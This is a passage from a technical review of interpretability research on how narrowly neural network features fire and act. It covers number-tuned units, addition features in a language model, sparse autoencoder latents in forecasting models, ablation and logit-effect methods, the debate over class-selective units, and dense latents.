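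The researchers counted a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and showed no significant effect of the style or of the combination of style and number. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer before classification, 3,601 (9.6%) met this test. Most of these responded most strongly to small numbers, with 1,110 peaking at 1 and 826 at 2. Only 19 peaked at 22, but the count rose to 133 at 30, the end of the range.

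Some of the units at the two ends resemble E. The activity of about 0.5% of the layer's units rose or fell steadily with number, and the test classified these units as tuned to 30 or to 1. They make up about 190 of the 1,243 units with a peak at either end. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that an earlier network, trained on 51,200 images of up to 32 objects, also had some hidden units that represented number by a steady change in activity, without any preferred number.

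Nasr and colleagues measured tuning width by averaging the curves of all units with the same preferred number and fitting a Gaussian to each average. The standard deviation of the fit grew with the preferred number (r = 0.96). When they plotted the same curves on a logarithmic scale, the width no longer depended significantly on the preferred number (r = 0.20, p = 0.47). Equal widths on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so a unit tuned to 4 that keeps at least half its peak response from 2 to 8 dots is as wide as a unit tuned to 8 that does so from 4 to 16, although the second interval is twice as long in dots. A claim that one feature is narrower than another therefore has to specify the scale.

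The averaging also limits what these widths show about individual units. An average over units with the same peak always has a peak there, and it can be wider than most of the curves that went into it. Nasr and Nieder (2021) later fitted the curves of individual units, using pictures with zero to four dots, in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*. Width still grew with preferred number, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.56.

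Their study also shows how a peak at the edge of the tested range can mislead. With zero to four dots, 29.7% of the selective units peaked at 4, the highest number tested. When the researchers extended the range to 30, a similar share, 27.1%, peaked at 4 or above. Many of the units that appeared to detect four dots may therefore respond most strongly to larger numbers, which the first test didn't include.

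A sharper criticism concerns the test for selectivity. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more pictures, and the share of units classed as number-selective fell to about 2% at 20 pictures per combination and to zero at 80. With the original number of pictures, 12.8% of units in a network with random weights were classed as number-selective, more than in the trained network. Zhang and Wu concluded that the units had appeared selective only because the samples were small.

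The decline is evidence against the original claim, but chance alone does not explain it. If no unit responded to anything in the pictures, about 1% of units (some 370) would still pass the test, however many pictures the researchers used. The share could fall below that level only because the test also requires that style have no significant effect. With seven pictures per combination, a small effect of dot size or spacing is hard to detect, so a unit with such an effect can still pass, whereas with 80 even a slight effect disqualifies it. The result therefore suggests that all the units respond at least slightly to the appearance of the dots, but it does not show how strongly they respond to number. Reporting how much of a unit's variation comes from number and how much from style would show that better than a pass or a fail.

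Units in a trained network can pass the stricter test. When Zhang and Wu trained the same design to identify the number of dots, 68.4% of its units were selective, and about 60% remained so when tested with 100 pictures per combination. The network identified the number correctly in 95.6% of new pictures. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when dot sizes varied 50% more than in training, mostly because of errors on larger numbers, so the units still depended partly on the dots' appearance.

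*Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also reports number tuning without training, in an AlexNet whose weights were shuffled within each convolutional layer. Nasr and Nieder counted 6,364 selective units (16.91%) in their network before training and 3,939 (10.47%) after it. The untrained units' responses were much more variable, with an average standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training. Their preferred numbers also clustered at the ends of the range. The number of tuned units is therefore a poor sign of learning, but the reliability of the tuning curves and the positions of their peaks did change with training. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also reports a difference between trained and untrained AlexNet for photographs of real scenes, where the network has to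 separate objects from their background.

One explanation for tuning in untrained networks is that narrow features can come from adding broad ones. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* attributes number-selective units to weighted sums of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. For example, suppose one unit's activation rises from 0 to 10 as the number of dots goes from 0 to 10, then stays at 10. Another unit's activation stays at 10 up to ten dots, then falls to 0 at twenty. Their sum is 10 at zero and twenty dots, and 20 at ten dots. A later unit that subtracts 15 from this sum and sets negative results to zero is active only between 5 and 15 dots, and most active at 10 dots. The sum has a peak because the responses bend; two straight lines would add up to another straight line. Random weights can produce such combinations without any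 training on number.

### How a language model's features divide up addition

A tuning curve has one axis, but an addition problem contains two numbers and a sum, so researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, used operand plots. They gave the model all 10,000 problems of the form a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99, and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. Each feature's plot is a grid with a on one axis and b on the other, and each cell shows the activation for one problem.

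The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to predict what the model's blocks of neurons output to later layers. Different kinds of features make different shapes on the grid. The table shows how much of the grid each shape covers, using idealised versions that have sharp edges and are tidier than real features.

| Idealised feature | Shape on the grid | Share of problems |
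|---|---|---|
| b is between 53 and 61 | one straight band | 9% |
| b ends in 9 | ten parallel stripes | 10% |
| one number ends in 6, the other in 9 | a lattice of points | 2% |
| the sum is between 88 and 96 | one diagonal band | 8.4% |
| the sum ends in 5 | parallel diagonal lines | 10% |
| the sum ends in 95 | two diagonal lines | 1% |

A curve over a alone would misrepresent several of these features. One of them responds to sums between 88 and 96. For every a from 0 to 88, exactly nine values of b produce such a sum, so the feature's tuning curve over a is flat across most of the range. Plotted against the sum, the same feature is only nine integers wide. Only the grid shows both its breadth in a and its narrowness in the sum. Some sums are also more common than others, since 100 of the problems add up to 99 and only one adds up to 0. Total activation would therefore tend to be higher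 for features that respond to sums near 99.

To compute 36 + 59, the model uses parallel paths that differ in precision. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a 6 and a 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Many sums end in 5 and several lie near 92, but if the approximate range is 88 to 96, only 95 meets both conditions. The approximate range can span up to ten consecutive integers and still contain only one number with the right last digit.

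The lookup features are there because one step cannot produce a general feature for a sum. A feature fires if its total input is positive, and in one step that input consists of a part that depends on a, a part that depends on b, and a constant:

input(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c

It follows that input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4), because both sides contain the same parts. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one of the right-hand inputs would then be positive too, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model can avoid this by first detecting specific combinations and then adding up the detectors for all combinations with the same result.

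The researchers tested this account by reversing the sign of chosen features during the calculation. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate path still put the answer in the 90s, but the last digit was wrong. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91. These results support the separation between the two paths, though it is less clear why the last digits were 8 and 1.

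Periodic features like G are part of how language models handle numbers. Researchers found that language models' vectors for integers have components for overall size and for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to values that form neither a single interval nor a regular cycle. For example, a feature for numbers that begin with 95 responds to 95 and to 950 through 959.

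An operand plot covers only the problems on its grid, so it misses other text where a feature fires. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts the end of an observation from its start and usual length. It also fires on citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year from the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9 in a citation for volume 36, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore responds to a narrow range of numbers, but in many kinds of text. A latent's curve can also be narrower than the underlying feature, because a sparse autoencoder may cover one continuous feature with many narrow latents.

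### Dictionaries for forecasting models

Forecasting models seem well suited to measuring value ranges because their inputs and outputs are numbers. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) studies Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter time series forecasting model. Chronos rescales each series and assigns every value to one of 4,096 bins, which it treats as tokens. Mishra trained a TopK sparse autoencoder at each of six points in the model, each with 8,192 latents, of which 64 are active at a time.

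The study correlates each latent's activation with known properties of artificial series, then labels the latent by the kind of pattern it follows, such as a trend, a season or a sudden shift in level. Of the 49,152 latents, 8,462 (17.2%) received a label. The share ranged from 3.1% at one point in the decoder, which generates the forecast, to 59.8% in the last layer of the encoder, which processes the past values. In the middle of the encoder, 1,024 latents tracked upward shifts in level and only 45 tracked seasons.

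Features like E are easier to find by correlation than features like F or G. On the integers 0 to 99, the correlation between activation and value is 1 for E, −0.15 for F and about 0.01 for G. A labelling method that requires a minimum correlation would label E but not F or G, although both respond to a definite set of values. Some latents in Chronos could therefore be unlabelled because they are narrowly tuned. Others could be unlabelled because they never fire or because they respond to patterns missing from the artificial series.

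Mishra also ablated latents one at a time, in 392 experiments, and measured the change in a forecast error called CRPS, where lower is better. Every ablation increased the error. The largest increase was 38.61, in the middle of the encoder, where the median increase was 1.26. However, these increases may not mean that every latent matters. In the longest run, on the last encoder layer, 200 separate ablations each raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet removing the 200 latents cumulatively barely changed the error, which was 3.59 before and 3.58 after. This would happen if most of the 2.37 increase came from replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, regardless of which latent was removed.

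*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) builds another kind of breadth into its dictionary, the number of variables a latent can respond to. The forecasting models it studies predict several variables at once, such as different readings from an electricity transformer. TSAE reconstructs each activation vector from a shared dictionary for all variables and a smaller private dictionary for each variable. A private latent is narrow by design because it can fire for only one variable, while a shared latent may represent a pattern that recurs in several. A penalty discourages latents from switching on and off between neighbouring stretches of a series that look alike.

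The main comparison used the forecasting model PatchTST, three sets of transformer data and three training runs per method, with 2,048 latents available for each token. Liu and Xie measured how much the forecast changed when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations. TSAE reduced this change by 4.3% to 26.4% relative to the best of four ordinary designs. Its results on selectivity, and on how well latents tracked physical patterns such as slope and volatility, varied between data sets, so better reconstruction did not reliably make latents easier to interpret.

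Neither comparison measures breadth by target value. Mishra's labels describe the shape of a series, and the selectivity scores in *TSAE* describe variables and patterns over time. A latent for rising trends would get the same label whether it responds to every rise or only to rises that end near the top of the range. Plotting each latent's mean activation over Chronos's 4,096 bins would distinguish these cases. But Chronos rescales every series first, so the same bin can stand for 5 degrees in one series and 500 in another. A latent that is narrow in bins may therefore still be broad in the original units.

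## Measuring which outputs a feature changes

Class scores and tuning curves describe when a feature is active, but not how it affects the network's outputs. To measure effect breadth, researchers remove or amplify the feature and record which outputs change, or calculate part of the change from the network's weights.

### Removing a feature and scoring each class

To ablate a feature and score the effect by class, a researcher

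1. runs a labelled test set through the network and records the accuracy for each class;
2. fixes the feature at a constant value, usually zero, and runs the same images again;
3. subtracts the new accuracy from the old one, class by class.

This gives a list of accuracy losses in percentage points, one for each class. Suppose the ten digits are equally common in the test set. Suppose also that removing the earlier feature A, which fires on every digit, lowers accuracy by 3 points in every class, and that removing B, which fires on every 7, lowers accuracy by 30 points on the 7s and has no effect on the other classes.

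| Feature | Loss on 7s | Loss on each other digit | Average loss | Effective number of classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The average loss is 3 points for both features, so only the losses for each class distinguish them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that the overall loss is the average of the class losses when every class has the same number of test images. The more classes there are, the less a loss in one class changes this average. In a test with 365 classes, a 30-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.08 points.

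The last column applies the effective number of classes to accuracy losses instead of activations. This works only if no class improves when the feature is removed, because a share of the total loss can't be negative. But some classes do improve. For example, if a feature helps a network distinguish 3s from 8s, removing it might lower accuracy by 20 points on the 3s and raise it by 20 points on the 8s, for an average loss of zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore plot each unit's largest class gain alongside its largest class loss.

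Accuracy also misses some changes in the output. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 60%, the answer is still correct, so the accuracy loss is zero. If the network starts to read some 7s as 1s, the table records an accuracy loss for 7 but nothing for 1, although the network now answers 1 more often. A confusion matrix, which counts the network's answers for each true class, would show the extra 1s.

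The largest class loss can be misleading when there are few test images per class. Suppose an ablation changes the network's answer from right to wrong on a random 1% of all images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the average class loses half an image. But among 1,000 classes, the one that loses the most would typically lose about four images, an 8-point drop in accuracy, even though the feature affects every class equally.

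The result also depends on the value that replaces the feature. A has an activation of 1 on every image, so replacing it with its mean changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes it. B's mean is 0.2, so replacing B with its mean weakens it on the 7s but adds a little of it to every other image. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. They used zero in their main experiments.

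Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose a network has two features that are each enough to recognise a 7. Removing either one doesn't change accuracy because the other remains, but removing both lowers it by 30 points. Testing them one at a time would make both seem unimportant. If both features are instead necessary to recognise a 7, removing one or both lowers accuracy by the same 30 points, so adding the two single losses counts the same damage twice. Testing every pair would detect these cases, but 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs. Researchers therefore often remove features cumulatively, in random order or in order of some score, and measure how fast accuracy falls.

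### Calculating the direct effect from the weights

A language model's last step multiplies its final activation vector by an output matrix, which has a column uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A feature with activation f(x) and direction d contributes f(x)d to the activation vector. If that contribution reaches the output matrix unchanged, it adds

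f(x) × (d · uₜ)

to the score of token t. The products d · uₜ, one for each token, describe the feature's direct effect. Calculating them takes one matrix multiplication and no text. Liu and Deng also pass d through the normalisation step that comes just before the output matrix. This is an approximation, because in a running model that step rescales the whole activation vector and not each feature separately.

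The same calculation works for a digit classifier, whose last layer has a set of weights for each digit. Suppose B's direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the weights for 7 and 0 with the weights for the other digits. When the input is a 7, B's activation is 2, so it adds 3 to the score for 7. This multiplies the odds of 7 against any other digit by e³, or about 20.

Now suppose A's direction has a product of 1.5 with the weights for all ten digits. Since A's activation is 1, it raises every score by 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels:

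e^(sᵢ + 1.5) / Σ e^(sⱼ + 1.5) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the products, so A has no direct effect on the probabilities. If removing A still causes a 3-point drop in every class, the drop must come from A's effect on the layers between it and the output.

The method misses all such indirect paths. A feature in an early layer can activate other features or change which earlier words a later layer uses, without itself pointing towards any particular output. The products also don't depend on how often or how strongly a feature fires, so a dead latent can have a large calculated effect. Redundancy causes a different error here than in ablation. Two redundant features for 7 would both have a large direct effect on the score for 7, even though the network needs only one of them.

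### Amplifying a feature

A researcher can also strengthen a feature instead of removing it, either by multiplying its activation or by adding more of its direction d to the activation vector. Comparing the output scores before and after the change, over many inputs and several strengths, shows which scores consistently rise or fall.

Recording only accuracy can give the wrong answer about breadth. Suppose we add B's direction to every image with a strength of 10. The score for 7 rises by 15 and the other nine scores don't change. That is probably enough to make the network answer 7 every time, so accuracy collapses on every digit except 7. If we looked only at accuracy, we would wrongly conclude that B affects the other nine digits and not 7.

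Amplification can reveal an effect that ablation misses because of redundancy, since strengthening either of two redundant features still raises the score for 7. Amplification shows that a feature can change an output, but not that the network relies on it. Large strengths can also produce activations that never occur on real images, and the network's response to those may have little to do with the feature's normal role. Amplification may also miss a feature's effect if the network already recognises a class almost perfectly, because accuracy on that class can't rise much.

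### The dispute over selective units

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with a high selectivity index matter more to a network than other units. They used a small network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the increase in test loss, which is the network's error averaged over all test images.

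Selectivity was a poor predictor of this damage. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares their rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing highly selective units again did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Repeating the analysis with mutual information gave similar results.

Part of the negative correlation may come from combining layers. Selectivity increased with depth in the CIFAR-10 network, while ablations did more damage in early layers. These two trends would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and ablation damage were unrelated within each layer. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, they found a negative relationship in the early layers but none in the later ones.

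In a related experiment on 200 CIFAR-10 networks, the five that performed best on new images also withstood having units removed better than the five that performed worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explanations based on such units could mislead. One limitation they noted is that they had measured selectivity for classes but not for features such as textures or parts of objects.

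Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year by measuring the drop in accuracy for each class. They studied AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In one AlexNet, removing a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the overall drop, since (23 + 15)/365 is about 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

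The pattern was common in that network's last convolutional layer. Removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, but for more than half of the units it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Random errors are unlikely to explain losses of this size. The test had 200 images per class, so if removing a unit caused new errors on a random 1% of images, the worst of the 365 classes would typically lose about 3.5 points. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found that this reduced accuracy on particular classes less than removing single units did.

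They found that removing a more selective unit tended to cause less damage overall but more damage to the class it affected most. Morcos and colleagues were therefore right that selectivity doesn't predict the average loss, but this doesn't mean selective units are unimportant.

A unit's selectivity only moderately predicted which class would be most affected. Zhou and colleagues used three copies of AlexNet to train a simple classifier that predicted the most affected class from a unit's selectivity for every class, then tested it on two other copies. It was right for 38% of units, far better than guessing among 365 scene classes.

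Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever unit reduced that class's accuracy the most. Removing five units this way lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units had a negligible effect. Several units therefore contribute to each class, and testing one at a time understates their combined effect.

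How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When the researchers used dropout (randomly switching off half the units during training) in the last convolutional layer, the class losses from removing single units there became much smaller, because dropout had spread the information about each class over more units. The losses grew in the preceding layer, and overall accuracy was 2% lower.

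Two years later, *Selectivity considered harmful* examined a question that ablation can't answer, which is whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed with that unit in place. The new experiments instead changed selectivity during training, by minimising

classification loss − α × (mean selectivity of the units)

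A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers did not apply this penalty or reward to the output layer, which has to distinguish classes. They trained 20 networks with different random starting weights for each setting.

In ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and about 95% with a drop of roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell to about 25%.

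These results are strong evidence against the idea that image classifiers need highly selective units. They don't contradict the losses in class accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured, because a network trained without the penalty may still depend on the selective units it happened to learn, even if it could have learned to recognise bedrooms without them.

A layer can also contain selective directions even when its individual units have low selectivity. The researchers searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. The penalty reduced this maximum in most layers but barely changed it in the last two convolutional layers, so class-selective directions remained there even though the units had become less selective. Sparse autoencoders look for directions rather than units, so they might still find class-specific latents in those layers.

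It is unclear why networks learn selective units if they don't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* by tracking ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four groups of layers, but stayed high in the last group.

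The researchers removed channels (units) cumulatively at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In two of the first three groups of layers, this clearly did more damage in the early epochs than later. But removing channels in random order did even more damage at every stage, so the early layers never relied especially heavily on their most selective channels. In the last group, removing the most selective channels first did more damage than random removal at every stage of training.

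They then penalised selectivity in the first three groups with an α of −20. Applying the penalty from the start of training substantially reduced final accuracy. Starting it after one to five epochs had almost no effect, even though the penalty was much stronger than those that had damaged other networks in the earlier study. Selectivity in early and middle layers therefore seems to matter mainly during the first epoch. The researchers suggest that the network behaves almost like a linear function then, so later layers can reuse class information from earlier ones as a crude shortcut. If so, the selective units in a trained network are left over from early training.

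There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. A penalty of −1 from the start made little difference, so only a strong penalty does harm, and a strong penalty might disturb a newly initialised network in other ways too. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also hurt. When the researchers penalised selectivity only for the first few epochs, the network recovered over more than 20 epochs. They acknowledge that they don't know how early selectivity helps. The finding still shows a limit of ablation, which can identify what a trained network uses but not what it needed in order to learn.

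### Editing latents in image classifiers

*SALVE* applies these ideas to latents. It uses ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both adapted to the ten classes of Imagenette. An autoencoder learns latents from the activations just before the final layer. This autoencoder has no ReLU, unlike those described earlier, so its latents can be negative.

To suppress or amplify a latent, the method changes the weights of the final layer permanently:

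new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from activation j to class i, and cⱼ is the size of the latent's direction along activation j. A minus sign suppresses the latent, a plus sign amplifies it, and α sets the strength. Unlike ablation, suppression weakens every activation that the latent uses, even on images where the latent is inactive. It also weakens any other latents that use the same activations.

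Suppressing the main latent for churches in ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. On a photograph that contained both a church and a golf ball, either suppressing the church latent or amplifying the golf ball latent changed the prediction from church to golf ball. On the full test set, accuracy on golf balls was already near 100%, and amplifying the golf ball latent kept it there. Suppression worked similarly in the vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classes shared more latents and the edits had larger side effects.

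However, removing one class cleanly is weak evidence that a latent is narrow. *SALVE* also tested ROME, a weight-editing method, which removed the class about as precisely using only the activations from a single image. The final layer already has separate weights for each class, so class-specific edits there are easy. Edits to this layer also can't have indirect effects through later layers, so the results don't show how the approach would work earlier in a network.

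A latent for towers often fires on both churches and tower-shaped gas pumps, but suppressing it mainly reduced accuracy on gas pumps and hardly changed accuracy on churches. Amplifying it increased accuracy on gas pumps. A researcher who looked only at the images that activate the latent would expect it to affect both classes about equally.

*SALVE* attributes this result to redundancy. Churches have other recognisable features, such as steeples and stained glass, whereas some old gas pumps have little besides their shape. This explanation is plausible, but suppressing the tower latent together with other church latents would test it better. The latent also had a small opposite effect on chain saws, a class not associated with its firing. Suppressing the latent slightly increased accuracy on chain saws, and amplifying it slightly reduced that accuracy.

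*SALVE* also measures how much each class depends on its main latent, by finding the α at which the class's score (excluding a constant) reaches zero. If sⱼ is the part of the score that comes from activation j, an estimate of this threshold is

α ≈ Σ sⱼ / Σ |cⱼ|sⱼ

Suppose a score of 10 consists of 6 from an activation with |c| = 0.5 and 4 from another with |c| = 0.1. The estimate is 10/3.4, or about 2.9. But the first part stops falling when it reaches zero at α = 2, and the second part doesn't reach zero until α = 10, so the estimate is a lower bound. *SALVE* found the estimate reasonable for most images in ResNet-18 but much too low for the vision transformer. Accuracy can also fall before the score reaches zero, because the network changes its answer as soon as another class has a higher score.

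### Latents that promote particular tokens

Liu and Deng calculated the direct effects of latents in the language models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used three tests to look for latents that promote a small, coherent set of tokens. The ten tokens with the highest scores had to be similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and the scores of the top 100 tokens had to be concentrated on a few. One latent that passed promotes tokens such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and another promotes "your" in several languages.

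Averaged over layers, 24.0% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B passed all three tests for directly predicting particular tokens. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's latents pass each test by construction. Looser cutoffs raised the share in Gemma-2-9B to 50.5%, and stricter ones lowered it to 10.0%. The pattern across layers varied much less with the cutoffs than the share itself did.

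A latent can fail the tests without affecting many tokens. One that promotes the names of countries might fail because the names are spelled differently, and one that mainly suppresses a few tokens might fail because the tests use the highest scores. Latents that make the whole output distribution more or less certain have a broad effect, and they would probably fail too.

The researchers checked the calculation by setting latents to zero while the models ran. For each of 16 layers in the two larger models, they sampled 100 latents that had passed and ran the model on the text that activated each one most strongly. Where they could, they paired each sampled latent with a comparison latent that had failed all three tests, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Removing the sampled latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending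 on the layer, while removing the comparison latent changed the same token's score by at most 0.13. The sampled latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

This confirms that the predicted effects occur, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because there was no particular reason for the comparison latent to affect the other latent's top token. For a fairer comparison, Liu and Deng measured the change in the whole output distribution with KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. The median was 0.02 to 0.38 for the chosen latents and at most 0.005 for the comparison latents. But the paired latents had decoder directions of similar length, not necessarily similar activations. Each chosen latent was at its strongest on the text, so removing it may have removed more.

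Many latents also work through attention, which the direct calculation misses. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each available position, and this comparison determines where the head takes information from. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key weights to predict which latents would strongly affect where a head attends. They classed a latent as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its predicted attention went to just ten other latents. Query specialists made up 39.5% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, 53.8% in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them changed the attention pattern by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, compared with less than 0.002 for similar non-specialist latents. These experiments show an effect on the next layer, but not how many output tokens change as a result.

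In Llama-3.1-8B, too, what makes a latent fire doesn't determine which outputs it changes. Liu and Deng also multiplied each latent's encoder weights by the model's input embeddings, which estimates which tokens would activate it, and applied the same three tests. In the first layers, a large share of latents passed on the input side, so they appear to respond to small groups of related tokens, but almost none passed on the output side. In the final layer, more than half passed on the output side and almost none on the input side. Like the French-request feature, one of the early latents could fire rarely and still change much of the output, but measuring that would require removing it and running the remaining layers.

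## Features that are active on a large share of inputs

Many sparse autoencoder dictionaries contain dense latents, which fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, even though training limits how many latents can be active at once. These latents could correspond to features that the network represents on much of its input, which would make them global in firing breadth. They could also be artefacts of training the autoencoder, in which case their density would not be evidence about the network.

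### The same dense latents in many GPT-2 dictionaries

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inspected the densest latents in several TopK autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same latents kept appearing, although the autoencoders differed in width and other settings. The two densest tracked position in the text. One was stronger towards the end and active on about 40% of tokens, while the other was stronger near the beginning and active on about 35%. Another marked the first token (30%), and another marked repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves (20%).

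The first-token latent's density is misleading. Its activation was usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token and much weaker on the others. The researchers suspected that the weak activations were interference from vectors that happened to overlap with the latent's direction. With a higher firing threshold, the same latent would fire about once per text. The repetition latent's strongest activations also had a clear meaning, but a random sample of its activations did not.

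Two other observations suggested that some dense latents were artefacts. First, the ten densest latents often included pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the less dense latent of each pair seemed uninterpretable. The researchers guessed that training had failed to find a better solution, and that one latent was cancelling unwanted activations of the other. Second, dense latents became more common when the autoencoder could use 512 latents at a time to rebuild a vector of only 768 numbers. An autoencoder allowed that many latents can learn the directions that explain the most variance and use them on nearly every token. These latents were also noticeably harder to interpret.

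### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. They used layer 25, the last layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and 1 billion tokens of text. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder and find the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.
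2. Remove from every activation vector the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents, then train a new autoencoder on what remains.
3. As a control, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents from the original vectors, and train a third autoencoder.

Almost no dense latents reappeared in the second autoencoder, whereas the control still had many. This suggests that dense latents don't come from the training procedure alone. The result was the same with 16,384 latents and with 32,768. The number of dense latents also levelled off within about 100,000 steps and stayed there, so insufficient training doesn't explain them either.

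This is good evidence that something in the network's activations causes dense latents, but the experiment can't show what it is. Any strong signal present on many tokens would give the same result, even if it carried no information about the text.

### Opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. They gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

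Here e is a latent's encoder direction, d is its decoder direction, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is −1 if they are exactly opposite. If the two cosines are −0.96 and −0.97, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but a separate check found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. This was true in GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

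We would expect a pair like this if the network represents a quantity that can be positive or negative. Latents can't have negative activations, so the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign. A quantity that is always positive can also be split between two latents. Suppose stroke thickness takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. The autoencoder's constant offset can supply the average of 3, which leaves values from −2 to 2. One latent then fires on thick strokes (40% of images), an opposite latent fires on thin strokes (another 40%), and neither fires on strokes of average thickness. The feature is present on every image, but each latent has a density of only 40%.

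This explanation also fits a finding in the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that most dense latents never fire on the same token as their opposite. If that is right, these latents can't be cancelling their opposites' unwanted activations, which is what Gao and colleagues had guessed they did.

The workshop paper also reports that autoencoders with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different latents within it, which is a reason to be careful about interpreting any single dense latent. Suppose a network represents both position in the sentence and position in the paragraph on every token. Two latents that each mix the two positions can rebuild the vector as well as two that separate them. Sparsity normally helps an autoencoder find the right directions, but it helps little when both features are nearly always present. Sun and colleagues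 accept that their dense latents may be such mixtures.

Whether dense latents are real also affects how to build dictionaries. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tried to get rid of them by changing the sparsity penalty. A reader objected in a forum reply that such latents might be the basis directions of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them into rarer latents could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary a less faithful description of the network. The retraining experiment, which Rajamanoharan co-authored, supports this objection.

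### Six types of dense latent

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They identified six types of dense latents, using an automatic test for each.

| Type | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
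| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
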